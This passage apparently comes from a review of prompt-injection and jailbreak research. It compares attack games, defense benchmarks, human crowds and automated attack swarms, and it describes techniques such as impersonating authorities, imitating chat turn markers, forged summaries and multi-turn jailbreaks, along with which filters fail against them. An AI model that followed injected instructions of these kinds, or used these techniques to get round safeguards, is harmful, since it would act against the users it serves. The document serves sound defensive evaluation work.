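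In Tensor Trust, the richest players kept reusing the same attacks on weakly defended accounts. Toyer and colleagues responded by restricting attacks against lower-ranked players, for example by banning vowels. This made the attacks more varied, but some of that variety came from rules that real attackers don't face. Players also copied attacks that had worked on their own accounts. One trick, which used a rare token that GPT-3.5 Turbo handled strangely, spread through the game within weeks. A defense that survived the game during that period had mostly faced whichever attacks were popular at the time.

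LLMail-Inject players learned only whether the assistant had retrieved their email, whether the defense had caught it, and whether the tool call and its contents were correct. They couldn't read the assistant's reply, and failed attempts carried no penalty. The top teams often imitated the markers that separate turns in a chat, and the organizers removed such markers from the emails in the second round. So results from the first round would exaggerate the danger to any product that already removed these markers.

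Free attempts can also make a defense look better than it is. Pfister and colleagues estimated that, with the combined defense, locking players out after three blocked messages would have stopped 75% of the attackers whose final prompt got past every defense. The lockout works because Gandalf players experiment on the live target. Someone who could practice elsewhere, as the SaTML teams did, might arrive with a finished attack and never trigger the lockout.

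### Other models and real products

Toyer and colleagues turned their players' attacks into a benchmark for other models. They took attacks that had worked on at least one account, paired them with defenses at random, and kept the pairs in which the attack worked against at least two of three models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, Anthropic's Claude Instant 1.2 and Google's PaLM 2. After a manual check, 775 pairs remained for getting access without the code and 569 for extracting the code. Many of these attacks also worked on models that were not used to select them. GPT-4 was the most resistant to attempts to get in without the code, possibly because OpenAI had fixed weaknesses known from GPT-3.5.

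This shows that some attacks transfer, but not what share do, because the benchmark excluded attacks that worked only on the game's own model. A small test on real chatbots in 2023 suggests weaker transfer. Toyer and colleagues adapted three attacks that had already shown some promise and tried to make ChatGPT, Claude and Bard tell a joke about Kim Jong Un, which all three chatbots refused to do when asked directly. Across ten wordings of the request, one attack worked reliably on all three chatbots, while the other two did no better than irrelevant text.

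After the LLMail-Inject contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks from it on models the players had never targeted. The emails triggered an unauthorized tool call in 58% of cases on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini, 32% on Meta SecAlign 70B and 23% on GPT-5 with its reasoning set to high. Chen and colleagues had reported success rates of at most 0.2% for GPT-5 on agent benchmarks with fixed templates. Emails written to attack two small models therefore succeeded against GPT-5, a much stronger model, about a hundred times as often as the standard templates did. This comparison slightly overstates the players' advantage, because the replay counted any forbidden tool call, even one with the wrong address or message.

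It's unclear how much of Meta SecAlign's protection carried over. Its 32% rate is far above its rate against AgentDojo's template, but Abdelnabi and colleagues give no figure for the same Llama model without the SecAlign training.

The attacks succeeded less often when the task changed, but many still worked. On GPT-4o, the success rate fell from 58% to 37% when a data-analysis agent with the same email tool received the emails as a file to examine. Abdelnabi and colleagues also had a language model rewrite successful attacks for new goals. The rewritten attacks got the agent to upload a file in 28% of cases and to delete a calendar entry in 45%.

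Attack techniques can keep working after the texts that first used them stop working. GPT-5.4 sorted the successful second-round attacks into 12 families, such as impersonating an authority or presenting a forged summary, and used them to write 500 new emails. Of these, 90 (18%) worked on GPT-5.4 mini and 10 (2%) on GPT-5.2. Each email was a single attempt that nobody revised, so these rates are a low estimate of what an attacker who kept trying could achieve with the same techniques. The results are also consistent with the near-zero success rates that OpenAI and Kurakin and colleagues got when they replayed old contest texts against recent models. A developer who tests a 2026 model only on game texts from 2023 or 2024 will probably learn very little about it.

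### Other defenses and later rounds

Attackers who could adapt moved easily from one SaTML defense to another. Of the 65 teams that attacked, 35 extracted at least one secret. Those 35 teams broke an average of about 17 of the 44 defenses each, for a total of 610 successful team-defense pairs. The winning teams describe a common attack that worked on many defenses and that they adjusted for the harder ones.

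A less encouraging explanation is that transfer may have been easy because the defenses were alike. Debenedetti and colleagues note that participants expected other teams to build defenses similar to their own, and were right. Two of the three winning teams in the attack phase had also won prizes for their defenses. When attackers and defenders come from the same small community, attackers can guess a lot about defenses they haven't seen. Attacks might succeed less often if either the attacker or the defense came from outside that community.

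Pfister and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer between defenses when attackers can't adapt them. They took the last prompt from each Gandalf session and sent it to all three middle defenses. Only 14.5% of the prompts failed against all three, which they take as a sign that the defenses catch different attacks and work better in combination. But the figure is low partly because of how they chose the prompts. A session often ended because its last prompt had just revealed the password, so many of these prompts had already beaten one of the three defenses.

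LLMail-Inject's second round comes closest to a test on later attackers. It attracted 110 more teams, and a blocklist rejected close paraphrases of attacks that had succeeded in the first round. Abdelnabi and colleagues then ran several detectors on every email from either round that had triggered the tool. The table gives the share each detector caught. The three versions of TaskTracker monitor different Microsoft models.

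| Detector | First round (25,323 attacks) | Second round (3,688 attacks) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shield, original | 60.4% | 42.5% |
| Prompt Shield, updated | 67.8% | 48.7% |
| TaskTracker, Phi-3 | 76.1% | 89.6% |
| TaskTracker, Phi-3.5 | 94.9% | 99.1% |
| TaskTracker, Phi-4 | 88.1% | 99.8% |
| Language-model judge | 99.4% | 96.5% |

A developer who saw only the first column would have overestimated Prompt Shield and underestimated TaskTracker. The original Prompt Shield's miss rate rose from 40% to 58%, while that of the Phi-3 version of TaskTracker fell from 24% to 10%. The broad ranking carried over, since both versions of Prompt Shield came last each time. This suggests that game results may be more useful for identifying which of several defenses is weak than for predicting how often any of them will fail.

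The two rounds differed in too many ways to support a firmer conclusion. In the second, the organizers also changed the assistant's instructions, cleaned the incoming emails, revised the judge's prompt and dropped two of the four scenarios. Abdelnabi and colleagues say they can't separate the effects of these changes. However, they think the attacks became harder to stop, because the later emails also evaded first-round defenses more often in some cases, particularly the text classifier.

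Repairs after the first round seem to have helped. In the first round's hardest scenario, a sixth of the teams that attacked GPT-4o-mini with all defenses active succeeded. In the second round, no team beat that model with all defenses active. However, false alarms would be a considerable problem in a real inbox. With the contest's thresholds and prompts, the combined detectors flagged 10% of 1,000 ordinary emails from the company Enron.

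### Holding out some of the players

A more direct test would arrange a game's data as a grid, with a row for each attacker and a column for each defense. Each cell records whether that attacker broke that defense. The analysis then has four steps:

1. Divide the players at random into two groups.
2. Use only the first group's attacks to choose or tune a defense.
3. Measure how often each group succeeds with that defense and without any defense.
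4. Repeat with many different divisions and average the results.

The third step yields the four numbers needed to calculate the overfitting gap, with the first group as the tested attacker and the second as the new one. A gap near zero would mean that, within this game, results from some players predict results from others. If the gap is large, what a developer learns by tuning a defense on 100 players would apply mainly to those players.

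None of these papers reports such a test, although the data for one exist. Tensor Trust, the SaTML contest and LLMail-Inject all released attempts labeled by player or team. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend splitting their data by team and round when training a defense, to keep near-copies of training attacks out of the test set.

Dividing the chats randomly by attempt would be a serious mistake, because variants of the same attack would end up in both groups and a filter could do well on the "new" attacks by memorizing the old ones. The 137,000 SaTML chats contain only about 41,000 different first messages, and the first 20 characters of those messages take only 6,402 different forms. Dividing by player solves most of this problem, but not in a game like Tensor Trust, where successful attacks spread between players. There the second group should also come from a later period.

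The simplest test needs no new experiments. One could split the teams in the SaTML data into two groups, rank the 44 defenses by how many teams in the first group broke them, and see whether the second group produces the same ranking. This would be more realistic than a replay because the data come from live attacks by people who adapted to each defense. However, the 65 teams tried only 1,186 of the 2,860 possible team-defense pairings, or about 27 teams per defense. With 13 or 14 teams in each group and a typical success rate of one half, each rate would have a standard error of about 14 percentage points, so a modest gap between the groups could be detected only by averaging over many defenses.

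The empty cells are also a problem because teams chose which defenses to attack. Some may have avoided the ones that looked hard, and a defense was worth fewer points each time another team broke it. Raw success rates similarly depend on where teams spend their effort, so Abdelnabi and colleagues also counted the share of teams that eventually solved each level. Gandalf assigned players to a model and setting at random, but players could still quit. Those in the summarizing setting solved the fewest levels on average, yet 6.3% of those who reached the last level beat it, compared with 2.9% in the general setting, probably because only the more skilled players were left by then.

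Any of these datasets could be used to train a new filter on half of the players' attacks and test it on the other half's. But the second group wrote their attacks without seeing the filter, so the test gives only a lower bound on the damage they could do. For a better estimate, the organizers would have to invite them back to attack the finished filter. Even then, both groups would be playing the same game for the same rewards, so a small gap between their success rates would be little evidence of how the filter would perform against attackers with other goals.

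### Moving a defense to another benchmark

Researchers have done more to test defenses on unfamiliar benchmarks, where the tasks and goals change as well as the attack texts. *PIArena*, published in April 2026, includes experiments on four agent benchmarks. The table gives the share of cases in which a fixed attack succeeded. InjecAgent ran on Llama 3.1 8B, and AgentDojo and AgentDyn ran on GPT-4o. WASP contains attacks on web agents, but the testers reduced each case to a single page of text. PISanitizer and DataFilter remove suspected injections before the model reads the text, while PromptArmor uses a general language model to look for them.

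| Defense | InjecAgent | AgentDojo | AgentDyn | WASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 42% | 40% | 37% |
| PISanitizer | 3% | 7% | 7% | 38% |
| PromptArmor | 5% | 6% | 1% | 37% |
| DataFilter | 0% | 8% | 3% | 27% |
| Data Sentinel | 2% | 32% | 39% | 25% |
| PromptGuard | 0% | 22% | 28% | 2% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 15% | 4% | 0% |

All six defenses look excellent on InjecAgent. PISanitizer and PromptArmor also removed more than 80% of the successful attacks on AgentDojo, but they were useless on WASP. PromptGuard did well on WASP but stopped only about half of the successful attacks on AgentDojo. Some attack success rates were low because the agents had stopped working. PromptArmor reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed on AgentDyn from 56% to 6%, and DataFilter reduced it on WASP from 62% to 6%.

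Defenses can also fail like this when the attack stays the same. Another set of *PIArena* experiments used one attack template, Combined, on 13 collections of documents with the small model Qwen3-4B. PromptGuard cut the template's success rate from 97% to zero on short passages from the question-answering dataset SQuAD. On long government reports, the template succeeded in 89% of cases without PromptGuard and 83% with it. PISanitizer cut the rate to 3% on those reports, although it had failed on web pages. Since the template didn't change, PromptGuard's failure on the reports must come from the documents, most likely their length.

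The same experiments can also be used to compare different attacks on the same documents. Combined adds several well-known tricks to the attacker's request, while Direct inserts the request without any. Without a defense, Direct succeeds less often than Combined, with an average of 56% compared with 72%. But Direct succeeds more often than Combined against Data Sentinel (26% compared with 12%), PISanitizer (11% and 4%), PromptGuard (30% and 25%) and PIGuard (27% and 22%).

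Data Sentinel removed 83% of the Combined attack's successes but only 54% of those from Direct, which doesn't use Combined's tricks. This gap is some of the clearest evidence of overfitting in the field, because a stronger attacker can't explain it. Defenses like this one apparently react partly to the tricks, the kind of shortcut trained defenses often learn, and an attacker can do better by leaving them out. Leaving them out didn't help against Meta SecAlign, where Direct succeeded 4% of the time and Combined 7%, but Meta SecAlign's average score on ordinary tasks was 58%, compared with 74% for the undefended Qwen model.

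Some attacks contain no instructions. *PIArena* planted false facts in documents that a model was using to answer questions, and the model gave the attacker's answer in 81% of cases. The rate was still 81% with PIGuard, 74% with PromptGuard and 67% with PISanitizer. Players in the five games won by making a model reveal a secret, print a phrase or send an email, so they had no reason to write such texts. A defense could therefore stop every player in all five games and still fail against this attack.

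Data Sentinel is the clearest example of a defense that did worse on benchmarks its designers had not used. *PromptSleuth* (Wang, Zhang and Gu, 2025) tested it on its designers' benchmark, on AgentDojo, and on a new benchmark that adds emotional appeals, threats, split-up instructions and several tasks in one prompt. It missed none of the attacks on its designers' benchmark, 49% on AgentDojo and 67% on the new one. It raised few false alarms on any of the three, so its alarm threshold may have been too high for AgentDojo and the new benchmark.

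Wang and colleagues have a stake in this result, because they built the new benchmark and propose a rival detector. Some of their numbers are also hard to reconcile. They report that Data Sentinel wrongly flagged 5% of harmless prompts across the new benchmark but 100% of those in its hardest part. The AgentDojo result is more trustworthy, because neither team created that benchmark and the *PIArena* testers independently found that Data Sentinel stopped only about a quarter of the attacks there that would otherwise have succeeded.

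PromptArmor's performance dropped much less in the same comparison. It missed 4% of attacks on Data Sentinel's benchmark, 12% on AgentDojo and 8% on the new benchmark. This may be because PromptArmor relies on a general language model, whereas Data Sentinel uses a model trained specially for detection. But PromptArmor had no effect on WASP, so its good results on two unfamiliar benchmarks would have been a poor guide to its performance on this third one.

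## Whether human crowds and automated attackers find the same weaknesses

Attack games use human players, while most recent adaptive tests use programs. If both found the same weaknesses, a developer could test with whichever was more convenient. Comparisons so far have had conflicting results about which is stronger, and people and programs rarely had the same task.

### Twenty-nine shared scenarios

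The most direct comparison comes from a 2025 competition that Nasr and colleagues held with more than 500 participants. They also ran their search program on 29 of the competition's scenarios. Each scenario combined a task and an attacker's goal from AgentDojo with a particular model and defense. The models included Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini.

At least one person broke each of the 29 scenarios. The program broke 20 of them (69%), with up to 800 queries per scenario. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them broke 75%, and the program did better than the other two.

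People therefore broke every scenario the program broke, plus nine that it didn't. Because people broke all of the scenarios, the results can't show whether the program could break any that people couldn't.

The crowd also made many more attempts. Up to several hundred people tried each scenario independently, while the program ran only once per scenario. Nasr and colleagues say the program's results vary a lot between runs. If each run independently had a 69% chance of breaking each scenario, three runs would break about 97% of them. The improvement would be smaller if some of the nine scenarios were consistently hard for the program. Starting a new run would probably help more than adding queries to an existing one, because the search usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200 queries.

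The paper describes people as more efficient, with the best participant needing as few as 50 queries. But that figure covers only one person, and if 400 people had each sent 50 queries, the crowd would have sent 20,000.

Comparing the program with individuals removes this advantage but introduces another problem, because people put much more effort into some scenarios than others. The best participant beat the program by only about two scenarios. One run of the 2025 program did about as well as one committed participant and clearly worse than the whole crowd.

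### People who didn't know about the defense

The competition also tested five defenses against people who didn't know that a defense might be present. For each defense, Nasr and colleagues chose one pairing of a user task and an attacker's goal, and ran it on six models with and without the defense. Participants saw a pseudonym in place of each model's name. The table gives the share of submitted attacks that succeeded, without → with the defense, on the two models that appeared in all five tests.

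| Defense | AgentDojo setting | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking | Models on which success fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MELON | Office | 2.7% → 0.3% | 5.0% → 2.1% | 5 of 6 |
| Prompt sandwiching | Office | 4.4% → 3.0% | 5.3% → 12.0% | 2 of 6 |
| Spotlighting | Slack | 28.8% → 43.7% | 10.7% → 21.4% | 2 of 6 |
| PromptGuard | Slack | 9.3% → 23.8% | 4.7% → 7.8% | 1 of 6 |
| Protect AI's filter | Travel | 2.9% → 4.8% | 12.8% → 32.5% | 0 of 6 |

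MELON did best on Gemini 2.5 Pro with thinking, where it cut the success rate per attempt from 11.1% to 0.4%, a reduction of 96%. Against the search program, it cut the share of broken scenarios on Gemini 2.5 Pro only from 100% to 89%. Part of that difference arises because the first result is measured per attempt and the second per scenario. But a rough estimate from the program's median query counts suggests that MELON reduced the program's success per query by only about a third.

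The most likely reason is that people who didn't know about MELON's hidden second run had no reason to write texts that would have a different effect during it. MELON may therefore protect against casual attackers but do very little to stop informed ones. Participants still produced 69 successful attacks on MELON.

Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash were more than twice as likely to succeed with PromptGuard in place. The filter only blocks text, so it can hardly have caused the increase. A more plausible cause is a difference in the submissions. Someone who had already broken the undefended version could reuse the same text on the defended one. The scoring also rewarded short attacks, which encouraged people to keep submitting shortened versions of texts that worked. Either habit could raise the success rate per attempt without any change in the filter's effect. A strong defense would probably have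 outweighed these habits, so the increase is still a bad sign for PromptGuard.

Each defense was tested on only one pairing of task and goal, which is enough to show that people can get past it but not to estimate how much protection it gives in general or to rank the five. Without any defense, the attack success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash ranged from 2.7% to 28.8% across the five pairings, so the choice of pairing mattered more than most of the defenses did. Testing six models doesn't solve this, because all six faced the same task and goal.

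A few of the rates are 0.0%, including MELON's on Gemini 2.5 Pro without thinking, although people as a group broke every challenge. The contest's rules may explain the discrepancy, because a submission scored only if the agent also finished the user's task, whereas the paper's main results count any attack that reached the attacker's goal. Very low rates may also have rounded to zero.

Results from people and the search program matched more closely on which models were harder to break than on which defenses were. Without a defense, at most 1.4% of people's attempts on GPT-5 Mini succeeded in any of its three pairings, compared with 4.4% to 28.8% on Gemini 2.5 Flash in the same pairings. GPT-5 Mini was also harder for the search program to break than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

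### Multi-turn jailbreaks in 2024

An older jailbreak study, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues at Scale AI, 2024), found a much larger gap between people and programs. It tested four defenses on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, using 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. For each request, up to three experienced testers worked separately through an ordinary chat window, for at most 30 minutes each.

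RR and the commercial product Cygnet disrupt the model's internal activity when it begins to produce something harmful. LAT disturbs the model's internal activity during training. DeRTa teaches the model to refuse even partway through an answer. The table gives the share of the 240 requests for which each kind of attacker got a harmful answer.

| Defense | People | Any of six programs | Best single program |
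|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| DeRTa | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% |
| Cygnet | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

A developer who tested RR or LAT only with these programs would have expected it to stop about nine requests in ten. But people got past RR on half of the requests and past LAT on three quarters. Successful attacks took an average of 13 to 17 minutes.

However, people could hold a conversation, while every program had to succeed with a single message. About 92% of the successful human jailbreaks took more than one turn. If that share was the same for every defense, people's single-message attacks worked on about 4% of requests against RR and 6% against LAT, close to the programs' success rates. These estimates are low, because people who could continue a conversation had no reason to perfect their first message. They suggest that much of the gap came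 from this difference in format, and that a program able to hold a conversation might have found many of the same weaknesses.

Li and colleagues acknowledge this and several other differences. Two of the programs could use the model's weights, but people could not. People also cost far more than programs, so a comparison at equal cost might give a different result. But the rules for counting successes were stricter for people, whose jailbreaks needed approval from the tester, a reviewer and a language model.

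The three defenses that the team tested against both people and programs still ranked in the same order against each, with RR best and DeRTa worst. Cygnet is the exception, with a 0% attack success rate against programs but a worse result than RR against people. But the 0% comes from its developers' own tests, possibly with a different system prompt, and Li and colleagues warn against comparing it directly with their 70.4% for human attackers.

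People also changed tactics when a defense required it. One tester had often broken Cygnet with a particular word game, but the game almost never worked on LAT, so the tester switched to asking for a different tone. A program that applies one method everywhere would have had little success against one of the two defenses.

The team found a smaller gap with unlearning, a different kind of safeguard meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. On 43 questions about biology with possible weapons uses, human testers recovered 51.2% of the answers, and the six programs together recovered 25.6%. The testers had unlimited time per question and spent 240 hours in total, so they again put in much more effort than an ordinary automated test involves.

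### Agent swarms in 2026

Two years later, Kurakin and colleagues used a swarm of attacking agents to test whether developers had solved prompt injection, since the human attacks from the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran now almost always fail on recent models. The agents found weaknesses that those attacks no longer revealed, which shows that developers have not solved the problem.

The swarm attacked 100 new scenarios built from 249 simulated tools. In one, the user asks an assistant to book a tutoring session, and text in the booking system's reply is meant to make the assistant record invented blood pressure readings in a health tracker. The attackers' goals in the other scenarios are similarly harmless and unrelated to the user's request. An attack succeeds only if the assistant calls the tool the attacker intended, with almost exactly the intended details.

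Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals because a model can resist an attack for two reasons. It may treat text from a tool as having no authority to give instructions, or it may generally follow such instructions but refuse when the requested action looks dangerous. Most earlier tests, including AgentDojo, can't distinguish between the two. A model that passes them only by refusing dangerous-looking actions would remain vulnerable to an attacker whose request looks innocent.

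The table shows the share of scenarios in which each model resisted. In the first three result columns, the swarm could make up to 150 attempts per scenario. These columns differ only in the model that runs the attacking agents.

| Defending model | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 4 Argon, all 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 11% | 3% | 1% |
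| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 7% | 5% | 1% |

A tester using either of the weaker attackers would have found no weaknesses in Gemini 4 Argon. The strongest attacker was still breaking new scenarios between 150 and 320 attempts, which suggests that the swarm still had weaknesses to find when it reached its limit.

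Small differences in the table mean little. In another experiment with apparently the same settings, Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted Gemini 3.8 Flash's agents in 17% of scenarios instead of 11%. This kind of variation is far too small to explain the drop between the weaker attackers and Gemini 4 Argon.

The strongest attacker also seemed to work differently. After trying the strategies it was given at the start, it checked the shared leaderboard more often and concentrated sooner on promising candidates. It was also better at making the attacker's tool call look like something the user's task required. Kurakin and colleagues suspect that attacking skill comes from general cybersecurity ability, but they compared only five attackers on this point, and only Gemini 4 Argon clearly stood out.

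Memory made a similar difference. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted Gemini 4 Argon's attacks in 35% of scenarios when the agents started with no stored strategies and saved none, and in 5% when they could save successful strategies and use them in later scenarios. Players in attack games also carry successful tricks from one target to the next, so a program that starts afresh each time lacks one of a human crowd's advantages.

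### Old human attacks and a live crowd

The contest attacks that fail on recent models are fixed texts that nobody revised for those models. Their failure shows that one collection of human attacks is out of date, but not that a live crowd would fail. It is therefore too weak to support the conclusion that programs can still break the newest models and people no longer can, although Kurakin and colleagues write that human red-teaming may be nearing saturation.

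The contest and the swarm also had different goals. Contest entrants tried to make agents do something harmful, while the swarm's requests were harmless, so a cautious model could have resisted the entrants' texts and still followed the swarm's.

The team's small test on AgentDojo, where most goals are harmful, suggests how much test conditions might matter. A swarm of agents running on the open model GLM-5.3 broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 7.5% of the AgentDojo scenarios and about 89% of the new ones. The harmless goals in the new scenarios may explain part of this difference, but the swarm also had 150 attempts there instead of 25, and Google's safeguards outside the model were off instead of on. To isolate the effect of the goals, a tester would have to give the swarm harmful and harmless goals under otherwise identical conditions.

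OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 have the same limitation, because they compare replayed human texts with a program that could query the model. OpenAI's comparison on the older GPT-5.1 is more informative because the people had attacked that model live. GPT-Red broke 84% of the scenarios and people broke 13%, whereas in Nasr and colleagues' competition people did better than the automated attacker.

That reversal may reflect how much attack programs improved between 2025 and 2026. The two comparisons also counted people's success differently. In the competition, a scenario counted as broken if anyone in the crowd succeeded. The 13% that Wallace and colleagues compare with GPT-Red's result is apparently an average, and a large crowd's best efforts would score much higher than its average. So neither comparison shows whether the best program of 2026 would beat a full crowd of live attackers on a current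 model.

### Pooling people's and programs' attacks

*Render Before Reading* uses both human and automated attackers. The paper's defense turns all outside text into an image before the model sees it, because models are less likely to obey instructions in a picture. Seven human experts, an attacker trained with reinforcement learning and a group of searching agents all attacked it. The researchers then replayed all of these attacks against six models on banking tasks from AgentDojo. A case counted as broken if any attack worked.

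The defense's apparent effectiveness differed greatly between the pool and the reinforcement learning attacker alone. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the reinforcement learning attacker succeeded in only 5.6% of cases with ordinary text and 3.3% with images, so there was little success for the defense to remove. Against the pool, the defense looked very effective, as the success rate fell from 97.6% with text to 9.5% with images. On Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the defense looked effective against the reinforcement learning attacker, whose success rate fell from 97.8% to 30.0%, but not against the pool, which broke 100% of cases with text and 97.8% with images.

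These figures aren't perfectly comparable, because the attacker's own results also include office tasks and average over several templates. Still, the change is too large to ignore. It went in opposite directions on the two models, so a developer couldn't have corrected for the missing attackers by assuming the defense was always somewhat worse than it looked.

The pool depended more on people for the strongest models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, because the automated attackers didn't target them directly. Any success on those models came from the human experts or from attacks written for other targets. The pool broke 14.3% of cases on Claude Opus 4.7 with text and 11.9% with images. On GPT-5.5, it broke 19.0% with text and 16.7% with images. Each drop is one case out of 42, so the defense had almost no measurable effect on either model.

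Pooling the results from people and programs is a sensible way to look for the worst case, but it hides which of them found each weakness. If both had broken exactly the same cases, the pooled rate would equal each separate rate. A pooled rate far above both separate rates would mean that they had found different weaknesses. *Render Before Reading* tested people on 42 banking cases and the programs on a wider set, so even this comparison is difficult.

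### The same techniques in different hands

Two attackers can break the same scenario in different ways, and a developer who fixes one weakness may leave the other open. The limited evidence on techniques suggests that people and automated attackers use many of the same ones. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy in their search program's attacks. The program disguised instructions with encodings, switched languages and imitated system logs, all of which people had done before. This isn't surprising, because the program relies on a language model trained on human-written text, including published attacks.

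GPT-Red also found some tactics on its own that people had already used. It beat the vending machine agent in OpenAI's office by adding false information that made its message appear to come from a trusted administrator. Players in Microsoft's email game had often impersonated authorities too.

In the 2025 competition, people broke nine scenarios that the search program missed, even though both had many of the same tricks available. The difference may have come from details of wording, persistence or simply the number of independent tries. To find out, someone would have to let people and programs attack the same defended model for the same goals, then sort the successful attacks by technique. If most of the people's successes used techniques that had also worked for the program, more runs of the program might replace much of the human testing. If not, more runs would mostly repeat techniques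 the program had already used.

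## How many different attackers a competition contains

Human attackers can be as repetitive as automated ones. If most of a contest's hundreds of entrants send a handful of messages and leave, the contest may test a model against only a few people's ideas. A low attack success rate is then mainly evidence that the model resists those few people's attacks.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

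The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena is a good contest to check because Dziemian and colleagues, who ran it, report how unevenly the entrants contributed. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for their developers, organized the contest and published the results in March 2026.

Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents that call tools, 15 involved coding agents and 8 involved agents that operate a computer through screenshots. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the attacker's chosen action, and a language model checked whether the agent's final answer hid that action. 8,648 attacks succeeded, about 3.2% of attempts.

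The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 37 scenarios that counted toward the main results, entrants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13. Attacks succeeded most often against tool-calling agents (4.8% of attempts), followed by computer use (3.1%) and coding (2.5%).

Dziemian and colleagues describe these rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single injected message, since entrants knew far more about each target than most real attackers would. But this bound holds only for attackers about as skilled as the entrants. When OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios, GPT-Red did far better than the entrants had.

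### Fifty people made most of the attacks

The 50 most active participants, about one in nine, accounted for roughly 88% of both the attempts and the successes. They averaged about 150 successes each, compared with two or three for each of the other 414. If the same 50 people led both lists, they succeeded about as often per attempt as everyone else, and had more successes because they made about 60 times as many attempts per person.

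A standard measure of concentration gives the number of equally productive people who would produce the same result:

*N* = 1 / Σ *p*ᵢ²

where *p*ᵢ is participant *i*'s share of the successes. If the top 50 had all contributed equally, and so had the other 414, *N* would be about 64. Contributions within each group were surely uneven, so the real number is lower.

Other crowds have been similarly lopsided. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's early models by 324 paid crowdworkers, about 50 of whom wrote some 80% of the attacks. An earlier Gray Swan contest, in spring 2025, drew nearly 2,000 people and 1.8 million attacks on 22 models in 44 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*. Gray Swan credits one of the contest's joint leaders with 924 "unique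 breaks". There were 968 combinations of model and scenario, so if a unique break means a first success on one combination, that person covered about 95% of them alone. A long list of broken scenarios is therefore poor evidence that it took many different people to break them.

Fifty busy people could still have 50 different approaches. To look for near-copies, Dziemian and colleagues converted successful attacks into vectors that represent their meaning, linked very similar ones into groups, and kept the groups that had worked in at least three scenarios. This left five groups with 117 attacks in total. Four people had each written one entire group, 98 attacks in all, and nine people had written the fifth. The largest group was 63 versions of one template, which presents the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel. The template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine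 models.

Successes against Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply at about the time entrants found templates that worked widely. If one or two particular people had not entered, those models might have looked noticeably safer. But the 117 attacks are only about 4% of the 2,679 that the organizers kept for retesting, so most successes did not come from these templates, although the search would have missed people who used the same idea in different words.

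It's harder to tell whether the crowd had run out of ideas. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that successes kept arriving at a roughly constant rate. But the organizers removed only exact duplicates, so a text with a few changed words counted as a new success. The constant rate could therefore have come from new ideas or from small variations on a few old ones.

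Some approaches were rarely tried. Only about 1,550 attempts, or 0.6%, used a language other than English or switched between languages. About 1.9% of these succeeded, or roughly 30 across all models. If one of the 13 models had a serious weakness in Korean or Swahili, participants could easily have missed it.

### Reusing the attacks on other models

After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks for each pairing of model and scenario and sent them to every model that could process them. In the resulting transfer matrix, each row is a model that the attacks originally broke, each column is a model that received them later, and each cell gives the share that worked. The table summarizes some of the rows.

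| Model the attacks first broke | Number of attacks | Worked on Claude Opus 4.5 | Worked on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | over 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | over 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, also worked on many other models, while attacks that succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, the most vulnerable model in the retest, never worked on Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that to get past strong safety training, an attack has to exploit a basic weakness in how models follow instructions, whereas a simple trick is enough for a weaker model. The U.S. government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which helped analyze the data, highlights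 the same asymmetry in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

Differences in scenario difficulty may explain part of the asymmetry. The 44 attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 come only from the minority of scenarios in which someone broke it, and those were probably easier for attackers against every model. The 276 attacks on Qwen3 VL must come from at least 31 scenarios, since no scenario supplied more than nine. In many of those, nobody broke Claude Opus 4.5. A fairer comparison would use only scenarios in which entrants had broken both models.

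Forty-four attacks is also a small sample, and two or three people could have written most of them. Even if the attacks were all independent, a success rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 7.5 percentage points. Some entrants probably adapted an attack from one model to the next, which would make the models' weaknesses look more alike than they are.

Still, a difference between 0% and at least 44% is too large to be due to chance. The usefulness of a crowd's attacks therefore depends on which models the crowd was attacking. Anthropic would have learned almost nothing about Claude Opus 4.5 from thousands of successful attacks on weak models, but the developer of a weaker model could learn a lot from the few attacks that broke Claude.

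### Whether another crowd would rank the models differently

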